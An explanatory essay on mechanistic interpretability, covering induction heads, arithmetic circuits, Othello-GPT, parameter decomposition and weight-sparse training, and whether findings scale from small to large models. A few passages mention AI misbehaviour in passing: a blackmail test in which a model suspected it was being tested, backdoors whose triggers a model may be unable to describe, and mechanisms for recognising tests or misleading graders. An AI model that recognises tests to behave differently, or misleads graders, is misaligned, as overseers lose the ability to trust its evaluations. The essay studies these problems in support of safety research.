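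Showing that a model lacks some dangerous property is harder still. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often in its writing than in the descriptions, partly because the random tokens usually missed the relevant passage. But the suspicion was absent even from descriptions of tokens right beside where the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger, even if researchers can detect the trigger by studying the model's mechanisms.

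## Whether mechanisms found in small models reappear in large ones

Universality is easiest to test on mechanisms that researchers explained in small networks and then looked for in large ones. The best-studied cases are induction heads, addition and a board game. In each case, part of what researchers found in the small network reappeared in large ones, though not always with the same function.

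### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", and treat each word as one token. Two attention heads predict the next word together:

1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came just before.
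2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer searches for positions that record "Mrs" as the previous token, and attends to "Dursley".
3. The same head copies what it finds, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The second head is the induction head. Its rule should work for any tokens, so the team tested it on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Induction heads still attended to the right places, although the training text contained nothing like this. The team also worked out from the weights which tokens each head attends to and which tokens it then makes more likely. In induction heads, both patterns mostly linked each token to itself, as matching and copying require.

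Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and found them in every model with more than one layer. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that had just formed these heads became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

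Some heads in the largest model did more than copy. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier counterpart of the word that should come next. Another was tested on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens.

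Induction heads in larger models don't necessarily work the way they do in the two-layer model. The team couldn't trace them through the weights of models with MLPs, so it defined them by what they do on repeated random text. A head could do the same thing by a different mechanism, and the team saw signs of this in GPT-2, where an earlier head seems to locate the previous occurrence of the current token and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

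### Their role in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes no ablations for its largest models. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head gives a fair idea of what it does. In a model with MLPs, in-context learning can also come from heads and MLPs working together. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found high-scoring induction heads in all eight small language models it examined, but ablating the MLP in the same layer damaged copying about as much as ablating the best head, or more. Large models also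 have many more heads, and other useful combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads.

Later researchers ran the missing ablations. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama 3 8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32 per cent, to nearly random guessing. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial task, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance.

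However, copying can't explain every kind of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which a model should continue with "Cairo", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers have proposed that models do such tasks using function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, in this case naming a country's capital. Adding these outputs to a model's activations as it processes a prompt with scrambled examples can make it do the task.

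In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked near the top for both, but function vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores. Removing induction heads can therefore remove some function vector heads by accident. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters harmed in-context learning about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads did serious harm even when the induction heads were left in place.

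Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token in a context than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three more models.

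In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, so a researcher who studied only that model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in larger ones. Studying small models may still have revealed an early stage of the mechanism found in larger ones. Many function vector heads began training as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn function vector heads.

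### Addition

Small networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by combining their angles. Language models learn from text to do ordinary addition, in which sums don't wrap around.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) nevertheless found circles in how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. They describe each number from 0 to 99 by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line that tracks its size. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

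In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and 59 is at 0.9. These add to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add to 0.95, the position of 95. A small error there could produce 94 or 96, but the circles with shorter periods help rule those out.

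To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with the ones their formula predicts. In the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. The formula worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, where the increases were 5.2 and 7.9.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that all three models it studies use the clock algorithm, but its experiments couldn't isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum. The paper infers this step from its inputs and outputs. In toy networks, the clock and pizza algorithms both start by representing numbers as points on circles, so finding circles isn't enough to tell which algorithm a model uses.

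Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and described them quite differently. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because many of them make that number more likely. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do arithmetic correctly. The team matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple rules like this and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

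The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that activates for every even sum follows a simple rule and also fits a circle that repeats every two numbers. The accounts differ mainly on how well the neurons work together.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two parallel routes. When it adds 36 and 59, one route gives a total of about 92. The other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the closest such number to 92 is 95. This resembles the helix, in which the circles with short periods determine the last digit and the line gives a rough size. But a memorised table of single-digit sums could also supply the 5, so the resemblance doesn't show that Claude adds by rotation.

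### Months of the year

Months provide a more direct test of whether language models use the toy networks' algorithm, because they wrap around after 12. Llama 3.1 8B also represents them in a circle, so it could find the month six months after August by moving half a turn from August.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a model asked which month comes six months after August adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than doing the addition on a circular representation of the months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt made it answer "14". The circular representation of the answer became detectable only several layers after the model had combined the two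 inputs.

The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The mechanism relies on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Ablating them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and the outputs within each group add up to a vector that points to the answer on a circle with that period. These neurons are much better coordinated than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests.

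Llama therefore uses waves to represent sums, as the toy networks do, but it doesn't use their method of wrapping around. The toy task rewarded a network only for learning one modulus. A language model already needs ordinary addition for many purposes, and reusing it to calculate months may be easier than learning a separate method. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and didn't work out how it turns 14 into February.

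Similar representations can also arise for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and in older word vectors. The frequencies of numbers in the training text show the same pattern, presumably because people favour round numbers. When the team trained several kinds of network on the same text, a linear probe could usually recover a number's last digit from a transformer's number vectors. The probe did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's pattern was stronger. Finding the same pattern in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

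### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The network received only the moves, but nonlinear probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations, and changing this internal board could change the moves it predicted. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

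*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had been trained to classify them as black or white. Representing discs relative to the current player makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same rules then apply on every turn. Linear probes worked with these relative labels, and adding vectors to the activations could control which moves the network predicted as legal.

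Smaller versions of Othello-GPT show that a network can represent the board without using that representation. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer model made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and its activations contained a linear representation of the board. Changing that representation didn't affect the model's moves in the expected way, though it did in a four-layer model. Llama similarly represents the months as a circle but doesn't use the circle when adding months.

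*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven families of models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that models learn the board. The networks are larger, but the task is still Othello. Ordinary text has no equivalent of the board that researchers can use to check a model's internal representation of events.

The more general expectation that useful information often has a simple geometric form has carried over to language models. For instance, a single direction can control refusal, and Fu and colleagues cite work that found orderly arrangements of months, years and places, some of them circular. Othello-GPT is a good reason to try different labels before concluding that a representation is complicated, but not a reason to expect every representation to be a single direction.

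### A simple task with a complicated circuit

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, which makes it tiny by current standards. In this model Kevin Wang and colleagues found the 2022 circuit that Gao compared with newer ones, which names Mary as the person John gave a drink to. The task is called indirect object identification. A programmer could write the method in three lines:

1. Find the name that appears twice.
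2. Rule it out.
3. Output the other name.

The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which the team sorted into seven groups. Several heads do the same job, and a few make the right answer less likely. The 26 include induction heads, but here they help detect that "John" has appeared before instead of predicting what comes next. Researchers could work out the circuit more easily because they recognised induction heads from the two-layer models, but they couldn't have predicted this use.

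Different models can also use different circuits for the same behaviour. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters and concluded that it makes no sense to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability, because models with the same ability implement it differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits varied more with model size than with the type of input, but it tested only five models, too few to show what about size was responsible.

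### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues also found a clear example of self-repair. When they removed all the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. The team named these heads backup name movers.

Some compensation happens without any backup, because a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before turning it into token scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vector has 4 units in the direction of the correct answer and 3 at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 0.8 in the correct direction. If we remove a head that supplied 2 of the 4 units, the rescaled vector has about 0.55 in that direction. The head provided half of the signal, but ablating it lowers the result by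 less than a third. Olsson and colleagues warned that this kind of rescaling could hide the importance of individual heads when several do similar work.

In a two-layer model, few later components can compensate for an ablated one. A deeper model has more of them, so researchers who learned to trust single ablations in small models could easily underestimate a head's importance.

### Mechanisms that small models lack

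A mechanism can't carry over from a small model that lacks it. One-layer models normally have no induction heads, and the 70-million-parameter model has only weak function vector heads, perhaps because it is too small to form better ones. The translating head appeared in a model with 13 billion parameters. Mechanisms for recognising tests or for misleading graders also can't carry over from small models that lack them.

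Researchers can sometimes treat a mechanism in a small model as a simpler version of one in a large model. For example, an attention head that matches words with similar meanings across languages resembles one that matches identical tokens. But Olsson and colleagues couldn't fully reverse-engineer the more abstract heads, so the idea that both kinds work in a similar way remains a guess.

### What has carried over

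Small, reusable motifs are the mechanisms that reappear most reliably in large models. For example, attention heads that look for an earlier copy of a token and move information from the position after it appear in models of very different sizes, probably because repeated text is common everywhere and predicting it this way takes little computation. Researchers still have to measure how important these heads are, and which larger circuits they belong to, in each model.

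Representations also recur across a wide range of model sizes. Fu and colleagues could read remainders from the vectors that represent numbers in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. But many of these patterns come from the training data, and a network may contain one without using it for the task being studied.

Nobody has shown that an algorithm from one of these toy tasks appears intact in a large language model. The clock comes closest, but the confirming step is missing, and Llama doesn't use the toy networks' method even for problems about months. This casts less doubt on small language models as guides to large ones than on networks trained on a single artificial task. A two-layer model trained on ordinary text has to do many of the same things as a large one, and researchers discovered induction heads by studying such models.

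Yin and Steinhardt's work also suggests testing a mechanism at many model sizes. They ran the same ablations on 12 models of various sizes and found that induction heads mattered less for learning from examples as models grew. Comparing only the smallest and largest models would have shown that the finding failed to carry over, but not roughly where it stopped holding.

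## Whether methods built on small models can be scaled up

A method developed on small networks could still work on large ones that contain different mechanisms. Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training were both deliberately started on small models. The goal for parameter decomposition is to apply it to much larger models, while the main hope for weight-sparse training is to learn from small models what to look for in large ones.

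### Dividing up the weights

Transcoders describe a network using functions of a different form from the network's own. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to edit a model's weights precisely or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar data. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. It looks for components with four properties:

- They add up to the network's weights.
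- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Researchers can remove the components that an input doesn't need, in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The phrase "in any combination" matters because components can cancel out. Suppose one component adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so researchers who always removed them together would conclude that the network needs neither. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, which shows that the network uses both.

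This requirement also prevents a decomposition from memorising the data. Someone could make a separate component for every training example that produces the right output for that example alone. These components would reproduce the network's behaviour on the training data without explaining how the network works. They would fail the test, because leaving some of the other examples' components switched on would make the output wrong.

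To keep components simple, researchers build them from rank-one matrices. Each one reads a single direction v from the incoming activations x and writes a single direction u, so its output is u(v·x). A weight matrix W is then approximately a sum of these pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The method can split the matrix into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions. A second network rates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece rated 1 must stay fully on, while a piece rated 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on. Training lowers the ratings as far as possible without changing the model's output.

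### From toy models to a small language model

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in January 2025, worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components would have needed as much memory as 10,000 copies of the network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) used rank-one pieces instead. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a rank-one piece takes 3,840 numbers, while a full-size piece takes about 2.4 million. The new method was also less sensitive to its training settings, avoided shrinking the learned weights, and was better at recovering the known mechanisms in toy models. It tested whether the network needed a piece by removing random amounts of the pieces that seemed unnecessary.

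*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this approach to a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial induction task. It also decomposed GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. According to the paper, when a decomposition covers so little of what a model does, training can add new computation to the unused components, which may produce a small circuit that the original model doesn't contain.

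Random removal can also miss the most damaging combinations, since even 100 unnecessary pieces can be switched on or off in about 10³⁰ combinations. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore also searches for damaging combinations and trains against them. It also penalizes pieces that the model often needs, to stop training from merging unrelated mechanisms into one piece.

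### How well the decomposition works

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices in their four-layer language model. The matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and most of the rest represent tokens. The team allowed for 38,912 pieces, but training used only about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token.

To see how much of the model's ability the pieces captured, the team measured the model's loss with different sets of pieces switched on, then found when in training the original model had the same loss.

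| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a rating above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

By this measure, the pieces that the method identifies as needed leave out much of what the model learned. The result is still better than it looks, because replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder left GPT-4 with the equivalent of about 10 per cent of its training. This comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

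The team also replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with transcoders. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition did less damage to the model's predictions. But the team had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations and the decomposition to reproduce the final output, which gave the decomposition an advantage on this test. When the team trained both methods on the same objectives, the decomposition was no longer clearly better, although unlike the transcoders, it did not overfit to its own objective.

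The decomposition has two clearer advantages. Given eight times as much capacity, it used almost the same number of pieces, whereas larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones. It also works on attention layers. In one layer, a single pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in all the heads that showed it. Someone studying one head at a time could easily have missed this shared mechanism.

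### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that could still predict "her" with everything else removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. These six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did.

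This apparently excellent explanation failed a harder test, in which an adversary chose how much of each supposedly unnecessary piece to leave in and reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The team then searched for a set that could withstand such attacks and ended up with 150 pieces, but an adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443.

The six pieces do matter, since removing one of them from the full model made "his" its top prediction. But they do little to suppress the mechanisms that favour other words, and removing those mechanisms hides the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues think this probably affects much of the existing research on circuits, which rarely uses adversarial tests.

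Their own decomposition isn't very robust either. On a scale where 0 means the model's predictions are unchanged, an adversary searching for a damaging combination shifted them by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40.2 after 320. Some weakness is acceptable, because a strong enough adversary can break even a correct explanation by exploiting random noise, but nobody knows how much robustness to require.

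### Rewriting the model's emoticons

If the pieces are real parts of the model's mechanism, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Most colons don't begin emoticons, so making "o" more likely after every colon wouldn't have worked.

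The edit had the intended effect, but fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, sometimes did better. With 947 examples, LoRA changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the edit, both on nearby words and in the rest of the text. With only ten, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby words but more elsewhere. Editing by hand may therefore be most useful when labelled examples are scarce.

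The researchers call the example cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning worked better when limited to the one piece whose description mentioned only German. This is also a small, exploratory result, but it suggests the descriptions can help researchers decide what to change.

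### Training with most weights at zero

To avoid having to untangle a network after training, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train one that was less tangled from the start. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

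Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. The team tested its models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, it removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss below a target. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that carries information into or out of a layer. The team removed a node by replacing its activation with its average over the training data.

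One task is to close a piece of text with the right quotation mark. If a line of code begins with print("hello, the text has to end with a double quote. The model does this in four steps:

1. Two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the neuron that detects either kind to find the opening quote, ignoring the text in between.
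3. The head copies the other neuron's value to the current position.
4. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value makes a single quote more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the team hopes researchers could eventually find such circuits without choosing a task first.

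### Predicting a mistake

In another task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens with two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, and ten tokens with one give 0.1, so the model gets both right. But 40 tokens with two opening brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model would probably mistake a nested list for a flat one.

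Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in an earlier comment. These are strong results because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, but other ways of counting could also fail there.

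### What sparsity costs

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better, because there are more possible positions for those weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The team expects some improvement but thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. It also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

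The team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with learned translators, called bridges, between the two models' activations at each layer. They gave both models text that began with a double quote, then changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type to its single-quote value. Translating this change into the ordinary model's activations made that model much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

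The bridges can carry a concept from one model to the other. This doesn't show that the ordinary model uses the same circuit, because steering can change a model's output without revealing how the model normally produces it.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

The sparse circuits depend on the same kind of removal that produced the misleading six-piece explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and found that this removal could create circuits the model didn't use.

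A small circuit that performs a task is weak evidence that the full model performs it in the same way. This was clearest in a nonsense task where the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but removing nodes still produced a circuit that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

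Another test used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used to find the circuits, the two people were always of opposite sexes. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both people are the same sex. The full model got 81 per cent of those cases right, but many of the circuits got almost none right.

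Drori blames the way researchers remove nodes and doesn't reject sparse training itself. He set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also accept that researchers will need something like causal scrubbing to be confident in their circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent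 of the effect. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the effect while applying to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25 per cent.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 1.5% |
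| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short, reliable description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters and doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

### Finding sparse connections in existing models

OpenAI has suggested extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models to avoid the cost of training sparse ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this by replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs, whereas a rank-one piece in Bushnaq and colleagues' method can connect to every input and output.

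The product can't match W perfectly, so the method concentrates on the directions that the model's activations normally use. To reproduce a matrix equally well, it needs less than 1 per cent of the data that trained alternatives such as transcoders need. It also typically needed fewer connections on standard circuit tasks.

The team applied the method to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing one matrix is much easier than replacing them all, because errors don't build up from one replacement to the next. The team also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but had to fine-tune the remaining values to repair the combined damage.

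Yan and colleagues also tested adversarial parameter decomposition on single matrices. With its original objective, the method didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough to include in the circuit comparison, so they used a modified version. This is a reason for caution about scaling it up, although Bushnaq and colleagues designed the method to decompose a whole model at once. The sparse method's circuits have mostly passed tests based on average activations, and such tests can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Even when a circuit has few connections, people may not be able to understand what they do.

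### Interference weights

Even if researchers found the right features, the connections between them might be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026).

They calculated the model's virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one part on another through the residual stream. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to a possible next token. Only about 2.1 million parameters determine all of them, because each connection is the dot product of two vectors with 256 entries. Training can't set every connection independently, so some end up large even though they are useless or harmful. Researchers call these interference weights.

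In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because the direct path, the attention layer and the MLP all give "E" a fairly high score, even though each gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

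Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate such connections from useful ones. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Some harmful connections were fairly effective, but the most effective ones were nearly all helpful.

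Anthropic had earlier studied interference weights in a toy model, and this experiment shows that they also occur in a network trained on real text. But removing them didn't make the network easy to interpret. After the team replaced the MLP with a transcoder, the model had about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The 85 per cent cut still leaves about 50 million connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

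The team estimates that 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights might provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. It suspects that describing the model in terms of different parts would help more than finding a better way to remove connections. Measuring helpfulness for every connection would also take too much computation, even in this tiny model.

### Tests with known answers

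Researchers can never be sure that they have found the right parts of a real language model, so they also test methods on networks whose mechanisms they know, such as those compiled by Tracr. They can then count the parts a method misses and the parts it wrongly includes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that Tracr's weights are interpretable because of how the compiler works, not because of anything the model learned. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, makes its test networks more realistic by training transformers so that chosen parts carry out chosen steps of a known program, while training determines the individual weights. Researchers still decide in advance what the steps are and where they happen.

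Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by inventing a set of feature directions, combining a few at a time to make artificial activations, and checking whether the autoencoder recovers the original directions. This can reveal features that the autoencoder merges, splits or misses. But if the data consists of a few independent directions added together, it fits the autoencoder's assumptions exactly, while real features may be neither independent nor single directions.

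Parameter decomposition did well on toy models but still needed major changes for a real language model. Both 2025 versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models without searching for the combinations of pieces whose removal did the most damage. On a real language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that this adversarial search was important for identifying which pieces the model needed. A toy model with a handful of mechanisms has far fewer combinations for such a search to exploit.

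Someone who builds a toy network can say what its correct parts are, but a language model may not have one correct set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the "ground truth" mechanisms they look for may not exist outside toy networks.

Tests should therefore also include cases where a method ought to find nothing, such as Drori's nonsense task or a network with random weights. If a method finds a neat circuit for a behaviour the model never learned, researchers can't trust the circuits it finds for real behaviours. They can run these tests on models of any size, because the tests don't require knowing the correct explanation of a real model.

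### How far each method is from frontier models

| Method | Largest test so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Most of the computation in a 67-million-parameter language model | Explanations break under stronger adversarial tests |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute |
| Sparse factors of existing weights | One matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, or all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small | Errors build up across layers |
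| Measuring interference weights | A one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters | Too many useful connections, and a high cost per measurement |

Bushnaq and colleagues think parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" to use on models people care about. Decomposing a model with several billion parameters, without needing a much larger share of its pieces on each token, would be a convincing next step. The explanations would have to do at least as well on adversarial tests as they do now, and edits based on them should beat fine-tuning on some task where examples are scarce. The method would be failing if the number of pieces needed for one prediction grew as fast as the model, because nobody could then read the explanation. The method may also have trouble separating mechanisms in the same layer that are all active on every token.

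Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a sparse frontier model. They would like to build a series of interpretable models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for circuits that recur in ordinary models. They also suggest using bridges to study only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources and might be enough for a safety argument about that behaviour.

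This approach would succeed if researchers could use a sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake in a much larger ordinary model, then show by intervention that the same steps cause it. In the bracket experiment, a sparse circuit predicted a mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, but no intervention showed that the same steps caused it. If circuits from sparse models repeatedly failed to match those in ordinary models, sparse training would mostly help explain networks that nobody uses. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and a better method of finding circuits wouldn't solve that.
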